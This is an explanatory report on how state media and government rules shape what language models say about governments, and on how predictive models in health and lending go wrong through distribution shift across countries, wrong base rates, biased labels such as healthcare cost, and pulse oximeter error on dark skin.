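Waight and colleagues hypothesize that an institution's influence is strongest when it produces a large share of the text on a subject, repeats its main ideas in consistent wording, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Turkmen fits the language condition well, but Spanish does not, because no single government controls most of the news in Spanish. Krestnikov's results with consistent false rules suggest why consistent wording matters. Waight and colleagues have not varied all three conditions separately.

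Governments can influence language models in this way without intending to. The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence of past deliberate influence, but they expect governments to try. Wang (2026) reports in *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* that Beijing has launched a plan to produce and export training data, which could affect how foreign models portray the world.

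### State media in live search results

State media can also reach users through a chatbot's live web searches, even if it was not in the training data. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a US think tank, argues that paywalls encourage this. Many Western news outlets charge readers and block AI companies from collecting their articles, while state outlets are usually free.

How often chatbots repeat state claims depends heavily on the questions they are asked. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream outlets mostly did not. The models repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% of their answers.

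Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found a much lower rate. They asked five models 6,000 questions about Ukraine, drawn from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news reports, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even on questions about propaganda themes, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the Kremlin's account. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

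Both findings can be right, because the war in Ukraine receives extensive independent coverage, while GDI deliberately looked for subjects without it. A typical user's risk on a well-reported subject is probably closer to Greene and Shapiro's figure. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, also found that chatbots mostly debunked false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

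The language of a question also affects chatbots' answers. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The chatbots repeated pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. The test used only ten claims, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to differences in the sources and systems the chatbots use in each language.

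These results are compatible with the findings of Waight and colleagues, because a model can reject a particular false claim in both languages and still describe a government more favorably in one of them.

### Direct control of models

Governments and developers can also act on the model itself. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. To comply, a developer can filter the training text, change the post-training or block certain answers.

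Models made in China favour its government more than models made elsewhere. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of their questions, in both Chinese and English. Among nine newer models that Messing compared, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Neither comparison separates the effects of Chinese rules and training data, because Chinese developers may also train on more Chinese text.

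Such a model would be easy to misjudge in a test that only compared its answers across languages. If its answers favoured the government equally in both languages, the gap would be zero. Developers could also close the gap by translating every question into English before the model answers, but, as Waight and colleagues note, the influence would remain.

In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The White House budget office issued guidance to agencies that December. The order does not bind private hospitals, banks or employers that choose their own models. Its neutrality principle is aimed at partisan judgements that developers build in on purpose, so it may not cover slant that a model absorbs from web text.

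Developers can also change a model's political behaviour without a government order. Waight and colleagues cite two cases. In 2025 xAI acknowledged that a change to its Grok chatbot, which the company called unauthorised, had steered answers towards a particular political topic. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures. Such changes can take effect without new pretraining, whereas state media enters the training data over years.

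Non-Chinese models can also favour their home country. A 2025 comparison of 11 models by Guey and colleagues, cited by Waight and colleagues, found that US models mostly took pro-US positions on US-China disputes and Chinese models took pro-China ones. Some models reversed their position when the language or wording of the question changed. Loaiza (2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom around the world with a human benchmark. The models tended to rate press freedom too low, especially in the countries where it is strongest, but five of the six rated their home country higher than this pattern predicted.

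### Whether a model can be neutral

These comparisons need a standard of neutrality, and people disagree about what it should be. For example, if a model is asked whether China is an autocracy, it could give the answer that best fits the usual definition in political science, but the Chinese government would call that biased. Describing both positions would require a judgement about how much weight an official claim deserves. Refusing to answer would favour anyone who doesn't want the question discussed. The two principles in the US order can conflict in the same way, because an accurate answer is sometimes more favourable to one side.

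This is a good reason to doubt that any model can be neutral on every question. Developers can set narrower, more realistic goals, such as checking whether a model gives the same answer in every language, applies the same standards to every government, and says where a disputed claim comes from. A model that gives the same answer in every language can still be heavily slanted, so the first check is not enough on its own.

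A slant is also hard to remove after training. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily undo the effect of particular training texts without making the model worse in other ways.

### From political answers to decisions about people

The experiments described in this section measured how models describe governments and whether they repeat political claims. None involved a model treating a patient, approving a loan or shortlisting an applicant, so the idea that political slant changes decisions about individuals is conjecture on this evidence.

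State-controlled media in training data could plausibly bias lending and hiring decisions. If a bank asks a model to assess the risk of lending to a business abroad, the model might describe that country's courts too favourably. An employer's model might mark down an applicant who had worked for a newspaper the government calls extremist. Researchers could test this by having the versions of Llama trained with and without scripted news score the same applications.

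The closest evidence concerns vaccines, where the influence comes from health authorities, not propaganda. In a supplement to their paper, Waight and colleagues collected 1,128 official recommendations on when children should receive specific vaccine doses, covering 59 countries and 56 languages. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for each dose.

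Every model's most common answer matched the US schedule. Even where a country's official advice differed from America's, the models gave the American age 50.8% to 68.8% of the time.

GPT-4o gave a country's own recommendation somewhat more often when the country's language was spoken mainly within its borders. For recommendations that differed from the US ones, the team estimated that GPT-4o would give the country's own age 8% of the time if the country had 60% of the language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time if it had 98%. This supports the idea that an institution has more influence when its language is spoken mostly in one country, but even at 98%, GPT-4o would miss the national recommendation about five times in six. The questions did not name a country, so the language was the model's only clue to which schedule applied.

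## What goes wrong when training data stops at a national border

Language models learn from text from many countries, even though American advice prevailed in the vaccine test. But predictive models often learn from the records of a single country, insurer or hospital group. Such records form a data silo, a body of data that people can't combine with other data because of law, ownership, format or language. When people use a model outside its silo, the population or the rules may differ from those behind the training data, which is called distribution shift.

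### Why records stay in one country

A US rule limits bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. According to a Justice Department fact sheet, "bulk" means data on more than 100 people for genomic data and more than 10,000 for health or financial data, counted over 12 months. The rule covers anonymised data, so a US hospital group could not sell the anonymised records of 20,000 patients to a developer in China. It could hire a Chinese contractor who needed access to the records, but only if it met federal security requirements. The rule exempts ordinary financial services and some clinical research. It took effect in April 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Data Security* page, and has applied in full since October 2025, according to *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026).

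China also restricts the export of personal data. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026), an organisation generally needs a government security assessment before it sends abroad sensitive information about more than 10,000 people, or any personal information about more than 1 million. The other legal routes are a standard contract and, since 1 January 2026, a certification scheme.

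The European Union is trying to make health records easier to use across its internal borders. Its European Health Data Space Regulation came into force in March 2025, but most of it does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, research access to most kinds of health record is due to start in March 2029, and access to genomic data in March 2031. Countries outside the EU will be able to apply to join the research network in March 2035. The technical rules for that network are still in preparation. The Commission published a draft on 1 September 2026, according to Europalov (2026), a Norwegian website that tracks EU law.

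Even under the European Health Data Space regulation, countries will not share health records freely. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires researchers to work inside a secure computer system and lets them download only non-personal data. Applicants from outside the EU qualify only if their country joins the EU's health data network or offers EU researchers comparable access. Member states can also keep their own extra conditions. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* contrasts Finland, which broadly permits the reuse of health records, with Germany, which restricts research use and requires further ethical approval. *The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe* warns that national authorities may interpret the new rules differently, for example when deciding what is in the public interest.

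The EU and the United States disagree about what counts as anonymous data, which complicates transfers between them. If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, US law often treats the records as de-identified, provided the risk of identifying anyone is very small, while EU law still treats them as personal data. *BRIDGE pilot study* (Hou, Bisson and colleagues, 2026) presents a 30-step procedure for complying with both systems and a survey of 56 people about it, most of them medical professionals or researchers. The survey mainly covered the order of the steps, so it does not show whether the procedure works.

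Other barriers would remain even if the law allowed every transfer. Some countries have a national insurance database or disease registry with millions of records, and others have nothing similar. Hospitals use different codes for the same diagnosis and different units for the same test. A blood glucose of 7 millimoles per litre in Britain is 126 milligrams per decilitre in the United States, and a model given one number instead of the other would produce a meaningless score. Developers can convert units with a single multiplication, but doctors' notes in another language are much harder to combine. Credit files also tend to stay in the country that produced them, which causes trouble for migrants.

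Silos exist within countries too. *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare* describes separate and inconsistent data across China's 34 provincial health systems.

The models available to a hospital were often developed somewhere else. *Risk prediction models for macrovascular complications in type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a review of models that predict complications such as heart disease and stroke, found that most were built on data from Europe, North America or a single hospital. Patients in other places are more likely to get a risk score from a model that nobody has tested on people like them.

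### Three ways in which a country can differ

In the training data, the frequency of each combination of features x and outcome y is:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x) describes who is in the population, and P(y | x) is the risk that a predictive model tries to estimate.

Suppose a second country has more old people, but an 80-year-old with given test results faces the same risk in both. Only P(x) differs. A model that had learned P(y | x) perfectly would still give correct scores, but a real model may do badly on 80-year-olds because it saw few of them in training. The developer can compensate by giving their records more weight. If people aged 80 or over make up 10% of the training data and 30% of the new population, each of their records should count three times and each of the others about 0.78 times. This requires the ages of people in the new country but not their outcomes. Reweighting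 can't help if the training data contains nobody aged 80 or over.

A different base rate is easier to see if the same data is split the other way:

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(y) is the base rate, and P(x | y) describes the characteristics of people with and without the outcome. A disease may be rarer in the second country but produce the same symptoms. Then P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not, and every patient's risk is lower than the model's score. A developer who knows the new base rate can again correct the scores without following up individual patients.

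The hardest case is when the same outcome has a different meaning or follows a different rule in another country. If two countries have different numbers of intensive care beds, identical patients may be admitted to intensive care in one and sent to an ordinary ward in the other. The probability of the outcome given a patient's features, P(y | x), has changed, and the developer can't learn how from the new patients' features alone. The developer usually needs outcomes from the new country, unless the difference is a written rule that can be applied to existing records. For example, if two countries diagnose anaemia at different haemoglobin levels and the records include haemoglobin, the developer can relabel the old data and retrain the model.

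It is hard to tell which of these differences is present. If a model flags fewer patients abroad, the disease may be rarer there, the patients younger, or doctors less likely to record the symptoms. Most countries probably differ in several of these ways at once. Any correction made without new outcome data therefore relies on an assumption about which differences are present, and checking that assumption requires at least some outcome data.

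### How a base rate changes a score

Imagine a disease that affects 10% of patients in one country and 2% in another. In both, 90% of people with the disease have a certain sign in their records, and so do 10% of people without it. The sign is nine times as common among the ill, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 9. For every 1,000 patients:

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 20 |
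| Ill, with the sign | 90 | 18 |
| Healthy | 900 | 980 |
| Healthy, with the sign | 90 | 98 |
| Share of people with the sign who are ill | 90 of 180 (50%) | 18 of 116 (15.5%) |

The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

- At a base rate of 10%, 1/9 × 9 = 1, or 50%.
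- At a base rate of 2%, 1/49 × 9 = 9/49, or about 15.5%.

A model trained in the first country gives patients with the sign a score of 50%, and without an adjustment it gives the same score in the second. A clinic there that treats everyone above 30% would treat 116 people in every 1,000, of whom 98 are healthy. With the correct score of 15.5%, it would treat none of them on this evidence and might order another test. Using a model from the second country in the first would be more dangerous, because it would score these patients at 15.5% and a clinic with the same threshold would treat none of the 90 who are ill.

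The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. Here that ratio is 1/49 divided by 1/9, or about 0.18, so a score of 50% becomes 15.5% and a score of 80% becomes 42%.

If no one has published the new base rate, the developer can estimate it from the number of people with the sign. That number includes 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, so if 11.6% of patients have the sign:

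base rate = (0.116 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.02

This works only if the 90% and 10% are the same in both countries. If doctors in the second country simply record the sign less often, the estimate will be too low.

A common measure of accuracy, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), would not detect this problem. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen person with the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The wrong base rate inflates everyone's odds by the same factor, so the order of patients and the AUROC stay the same. A model can therefore rank patients as well abroad as at home and still give them all the wrong probability.

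### Tests outside the home country

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared imported and local models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers used two US collections of intensive care records, MIMIC-IV and eICU, and a Swiss one, HiRID. They trained models on one collection and tested them unchanged on another. They also trained new models on growing shares of the local data. These are the AUROCs for one type of model, a convolutional neural network:

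| Trained on → tested on | Imported model | Local model, 5% of data | Local model, 10% of data | Local model, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (US) → HiRID (Swiss) | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.748 |
| eICU (US) → HiRID (Swiss) | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.748 |
| HiRID (Swiss) → MIMIC-IV (US) | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.750 |
| HiRID (Swiss) → eICU (US) | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.702 |

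The imported model was usually better than a local model trained on 5% of the local data, about equal to one trained on 10%, and clearly worse than one trained on all of it. For the other two types of model in the study, the imported model had a much smaller advantage over the local models trained on the least data, so the amount of local data needed to match an imported model depends on the type of model as well as the countries.

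Dengue models taken from Vietnam to Thailand also gave the wrong level of risk. *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children* trained models on Vietnamese children with dengue to predict complications, including dengue shock syndrome, in which the circulation fails, and then tested them on Thai children. AUROC was on average 11% lower for shock and 17% lower for a combined set of complications. The two groups of children were so different that a model trained to guess which country a record came from scored 0.84.

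The models generally underestimated the Thai children's risk. One of them produced fewer false positives for shock than the World Health Organization's list of warning signs (13% against 47%), but more false negatives (26% against 6%), meaning children who went into shock without a warning. A lower cut-off would catch more of these children but raise more false alarms. A cut-off chosen in Vietnam would probably be too high in Thailand, where the same score meant a higher risk.

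Some predictions transfer between countries better than others. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) trained models on Taiwan's national insurance records and adapted them to US records with only a few US examples. The models did well at predicting heart attacks, pancreatic cancer, lupus, high cholesterol and high blood pressure, but less well at predicting intensive care admission and hospital readmission. The paper suggests that the biology of a disease is similar in both places, while admissions depend on available beds and local habits. The experiments did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the distinction between a different population and a different rule.

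*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes a much larger model, Delphi-2M, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. Its developers trained it on data from 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, and validated it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark, also without retraining.

Genetic risk scores, an older example, add up the effects of many genetic markers. Researchers built most of them from studies of people with European ancestry, and they tend to predict less well for people with other ancestries, especially African. Many markers help predict disease only because they are usually inherited together with a variant that causes it. That link may be weaker in another population, so the same marker is less informative there even if the disease works in the same way. Because ancestry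 does not follow national borders, the scores can also fail for people who live in the country where the data came from.

National borders cannot be blamed for all of these losses. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for sudden kidney failure in intensive care, found that AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 when models were tested on data from another source, sometimes just another hospital. The gap between the MIMIC-IV model and the full Swiss one was 0.07, within that range. The review lists differences in patients, laboratory reference ranges, coding and clinical routines as possible causes. Two-thirds of the studies it covered had not tested their model on outside data.

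*CardioMeta* (2026) trained a model on a US national health survey to predict diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease, then tested it on hospital patients. Its performance fell sharply, even though both datasets came from the United States. The hospital patients were sicker, and the labels also had a different meaning. The survey identified disease with standard measurements, while the hospital data relied on what staff had written in the records.

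### What recalibration can repair

If a model ranks patients well but gives the wrong probabilities, a hospital can recalibrate it by using local outcomes to adjust how scores convert into probabilities. This takes far less data than training a new model.

*Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested three formulas for the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke in a large Chinese population. PCE and PREVENT are American, and China-PAR was developed in China. Both PCE and China-PAR substantially overestimated risk in the highest-risk group, though this might be expected only of PCE, whose original data excluded Asian populations. PREVENT was accurate for women and underestimated risk in men. Recalibration brought most predictions from all three formulas closer to the actual outcomes. A model developed in the country where it is used can therefore still need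 correcting, perhaps because it came from another region or an earlier period.

*Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* argues that standard recalibration cannot fix one fault in PREVENT. The formula accounts for the chance that a patient will die of something else before having a heart attack, but it combines all other causes of death into one category. In the general population, the main one is cancer. The paper predicts that the formula will underestimate heart risk in groups with many deaths from overdose, suicide and injury. This is a proposed explanation for PREVENT's known underestimates among Black and poorer Americans, and other factors may contribute.

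Recalibration also requires enough outcomes to check the probabilities. *Machine Learning-Based Survival Prediction in Early-Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* used 505 patients at a Chinese hospital to test models trained on a US cancer registry. One model ranked patients about as well in China as in the United States. But 88.1% of the Chinese patients had the earliest stage of the disease and only 9.1% died within five years, too few to judge the model's probabilities reliably.

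### Whether to combine countries or train locally

Combining data from several places gives a model more examples and more varied ones. *Exploring the limits of localization* tested the benefit within one country, using data from 43,926 heart operations at 23 hospitals to predict kidney injury after surgery. Models trained on data from all the hospitals ranked patients by risk more accurately than models trained at single hospitals, and hospitals with few cases gained the most. Some evidence points to the same benefit across borders. In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, a model trained on US patients did worse on patients in Amsterdam, and training on both sets of records made it more robust. The Amsterdam dataset had only about a tenth as many patients with septic shock as the US one, so Amsterdam had more to gain from sharing.

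In *Early recognition of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury*, researchers added records from a Chinese hospital to a US training set. The model became slightly worse at recognising kidney injury in US patients and much better at recognising it in Chinese patients. The comparison shows the value of including some local data, but not whether a model trained only on Chinese data would have done better still in the Chinese patients.

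Pooling data from different countries can do harm when their practices differ. Suppose hospitals in one country admit 80% of patients with certain features to intensive care, and hospitals in another admit 20% of identical patients. A model trained on equal numbers of records from both, with no field for the country, would give all these patients a 50% chance of admission, which is wrong for both countries. If the first country supplied nine-tenths of the records, the prediction would be 74%, which is nearly right for the first country but far too high for the second. Adding a field for the country would let the model learn both rates, just as the language of a question let a language model learn separate probabilities. But the more the model separates the countries, the less the one with fewer records gains from the other's data.

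A similar problem seems to have occurred within the United States. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models were trained on data from many hospitals and had performed very well on new data from a similar mix, but they did much worse at one particular hospital. Models trained on that hospital's own records, using the same method and the same kinds of data, performed very well. The likely reason is that a child's move to intensive care depends on free beds, nurses and local protocols as well as on how ill the child is.

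A reasonable rule is to pool data across countries when the outcome is mainly biological, such as kidney injury after surgery, and to prefer local data when the outcome is a decision that staff make under local rules. This rule is inferred from separate studies of different conditions, and a better test would train pooled and local models for both kinds of outcome in the same countries. Privacy law need not rule out a shared model, since hospitals can train one without exchanging records through federated learning.

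Other countries' data is not always a good substitute for a country's own. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) trained models to predict childhood anaemia using data from all but one of the countries in its dataset, then tested them on the country left out. AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, consistently a little lower than when models were trained and tested within one country. Results were best for Guatemala, which had a large sample and nutritional risks similar to those of the other countries. They were worst for Ghana and Liberia, where most models scored below 0.62. The estimates for these two countries were also among the least certain, so a clinic there would find it hard to tell how well an imported model was working.

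## How unequal record-keeping becomes unequal scores

A predictive model can be unfair even in the hospital that supplied its training data. Training fits the model to past records, but the same illness, or the same ability to repay a loan, can be recorded differently for different groups. A model that fits those records perfectly will repeat the difference in its scores.

### How missed diagnoses lower a score

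People usually get a diagnosis only if they reach a doctor, and some who do still leave without the right one. According to Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Rooting Out AI’s Biases*, doctors misdiagnose heart attacks 50% more often in women than in men, and multiple sclerosis often goes undiagnosed in minority groups. In training data, a sick person without a diagnosis looks the same as a healthy one.

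A model may learn who uses health care instead of who is ill. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all helped to predict strokes. None of them is relevant to stroke, but all are more common in the records of people who see doctors often.

A short formula shows what missed diagnoses do to a score. Let p be the true probability that a patient is ill, m the share of sick people whose illness goes unrecorded (the missed rate), and f the share of healthy people whose records wrongly show the illness (the false-alarm rate). Then:

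recorded probability = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p)

The first term covers sick people whose records are correct, and the second covers healthy people whose records are wrong. A model that fits its records perfectly outputs this recorded probability, not p.

Suppose doctors never record the illness in healthy patients, but record it for 90% of sick patients in group A and 60% in group B. A clinic treats everyone who scores at least 40%.

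| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of illness | 50% | 50% |
| Share of sick patients with a record | 90% | 60% |
| Model's score | 45% | 30% |
| Decision at a 40% cut-off | Treat | Do not treat |
| True probability needed to score 40% | 44% | 67% |

The two patients are equally likely to be ill, but the clinic treats only the first. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because 30 in every 100 such patients in group B have the illness recorded. Other fairness checks can fail in the same way. A model that flagged exactly the patients with a recorded illness would find every recorded case in both groups, but only 90% of the people who are actually ill in group A and 60% in group B. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives an example of a model that seems fair only because its labels are wrong.

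The example assumes that the model can infer which group a patient belongs to. If it could not, and the groups were the same size, it would give both patients the average of the two scores, 37.5%. The gap would disappear, but the clinic would treat neither patient.

Models can partly infer a patient's race from other clinical data. In *Bias in vital signs* (2025), Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues trained models to guess the recorded race of US intensive care patients from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation alone. The best model scored 0.74 at telling Black from White patients, where 0.5 is chance, even though the researchers had matched the groups on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Among patients with heart failure, the models did little better than chance. With clues this weak, each group's score in the example would fall between the shared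 37.5% and its separate score of 45% or 30%.

The formula also treats every sick person in a group as equally likely to be missed. But doctors probably miss mild cases more often than severe ones, so the error will vary within each group too.

### Cost as a label for health need

The best-known case of a biased label is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, along with records of the patients' later health, data that outside researchers rarely get.

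The hospital ran a programme that gave people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients whose algorithm scores were in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. The algorithm used insurance data such as age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

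At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm nevertheless predicted cost, its label, well. In the top 5% of scores, subsequent costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Costs at the median score were also close, at $5,147 and $4,995. An auditor who checked only calibration for cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

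The bias arose because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients, but they could not separate these with their data.

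To test whether the label was responsible, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. They then looked at the top 3% of scores from each:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
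| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it flagged. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which the programme needed if its purpose was to improve health.

The study's most quoted figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a separate simulation, which replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions, information that no model would have in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label would achieve.

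### What happened after the 2019 study

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

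Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health identifies the manufacturer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion misleading, because spending was only one of many pieces of information and the doctor's expertise mattered most. The study gives reason to doubt that doctors corrected much of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

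Obermeyer and colleagues hoped a later version of the algorithm would include an improved label. Neither their paper nor the Hopkins article reports that Optum released such a version.

Other researchers have used the case to study biased labels more generally. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested the AEquity tool on the same three labels and found that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased one. The tool helps only if somebody has already recorded a better label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which risk factors a model should use when its label is biased. Adding a risk factor can do harm if it predicts spending but not illness, as distance from a hospital might.

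### Past decisions as labels

Some labels, such as managers' ratings of staff, record what a person in authority decided rather than what happened to the person being judged. Obermeyer and colleagues point out a similar problem in policing algorithms, which predict recorded crime, because recorded crime depends partly on where the police look.

Applying a cut-off to a model's scores can widen the gap found in the original decisions. According to Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health, 74% of White patients with broken bones in US emergency departments receive painkillers, compared with 57% of Black patients. Suppose a model learned to predict whether doctors would give a painkiller, could infer race, and had no other useful information. It would score White patients at 74% and Black patients at 57%. A hospital that gave painkillers only to patients scoring above 60% would then treat every White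 patient and no Black patients. A real model would have other information and produce a less extreme result, but for patients with scores near the cut-off, a moderate difference in past treatment could still determine who gets a painkiller.

A model can also use past decisions as inputs. Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health describes a widely used model meant to warn of sepsis before it occurred, but one of its predictors was whether patients had received antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. Such a score rises after a doctor already suspects sepsis. Patients whose symptoms doctors tend to overlook would be the least likely to get a warning, although the article does not report whether the model's errors differed by race or sex.

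### When experts disagree

Even careful experts can label the same case differently. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that a recorded diagnosis may reflect a clinician's judgement and the resources available rather than standard criteria. Such disagreement causes bias when different groups see different experts. If it were spread evenly across patients, it would make labels less reliable for everyone without favouring any group.

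Records can be unequal even when no doctor discriminates. Suppose one doctor recognises an illness in 90% of sick patients and another in 60%, whatever their group, and neither gives false alarms. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B see the first doctor, and the rest see the second, the records will show the illness for 84% of sick patients in group A and 66% in group B. Now take one patient from each group, both with a 50% chance of being ill. A model trained on these records would score the patient from group A at 42% and the patient from group B at 33%. With a cut-off of 40%, the clinic again treats only the patient from group A.

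Taking a majority vote among several experts can widen the gap between groups. Suppose each of three doctors independently recognises an illness in 90% of sick patients in one group but only 40% in another, perhaps because textbooks describe the first group's symptoms. A majority will recognise it in 97% of sick patients in the first group and 35% in the second. Voting reduces mistakes only when each doctor is more likely to be right than wrong, and in the second group each doctor misses the illness 60% of the time.

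Labels from people outside the profession can sometimes reveal such a shared mistake. Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health cites a 2021 study in which an algorithm trained on knee X-rays found physical explanations for pain that Black patients reported and that doctors might otherwise have dismissed. The patients' own accounts contained information that the usual assessment missed. Such accounts have errors too, since people describe similar pain differently. Where no objective test exists, a developer who keeps each label and a record of which expert gave it can at least check whether the experts disagree along group lines.

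### Pulse oximeters

Measuring devices can also work differently for different groups. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much red and infrared light passes through it. Darker skin can make the estimate too high, so a patient short of oxygen appears to have enough.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five oximeter models that England's National Health Service had given to people with COVID-19 to use at home. They compared the readings with blood samples from 903 intensive care patients, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on recorded ethnicity. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

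This small difference had large effects near the cut-off. The home-monitoring scheme told people to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. Among patients whose true level was 92% or lower, the devices gave a falsely reassuring reading above 94% between 1.2% and 26.9% of the time for light skin, and between 7.6% and 62.2% of the time for dark skin. Patients with dark skin had fewer false alarms. The standard measure of overall accuracy hardly reflected these differences because most of the error it measured was random.

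The devices were cheap home models and the patients were critically ill, so the exact rates may not apply to hospital equipment or to people at home. However, *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other data. Oximeters read 90% or above despite a true oxygen level below 90% in 6.6% of observations for light skin, 6.2% for medium skin and 18.9% for dark skin.

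A faulty reading affects a model differently depending on whether it is an input or the outcome the model is trained to predict. Suppose a model uses the reading to predict deaths, and patients with dark skin die more often than patients with light skin who have the same reading. If the model can infer skin tone from other data, it can learn to raise the risk scores of patients with dark skin, because the deaths are recorded accurately. Removing information about race could therefore make this model less fair.

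If the training labels come from an oximeter, the data contains nothing to correct the device's errors. The device with the largest gap missed 26.9% of low oxygen levels in patients with light skin and 62.2% in those with dark skin. If a patient with light skin and one with dark skin each had a true 50% probability of low oxygen, a model trained on that device's readings would give them scores of about 37% and 19%, ignoring false alarms. Including false alarms would widen the gap, because they are more common in patients with light skin and so raise their scores more.

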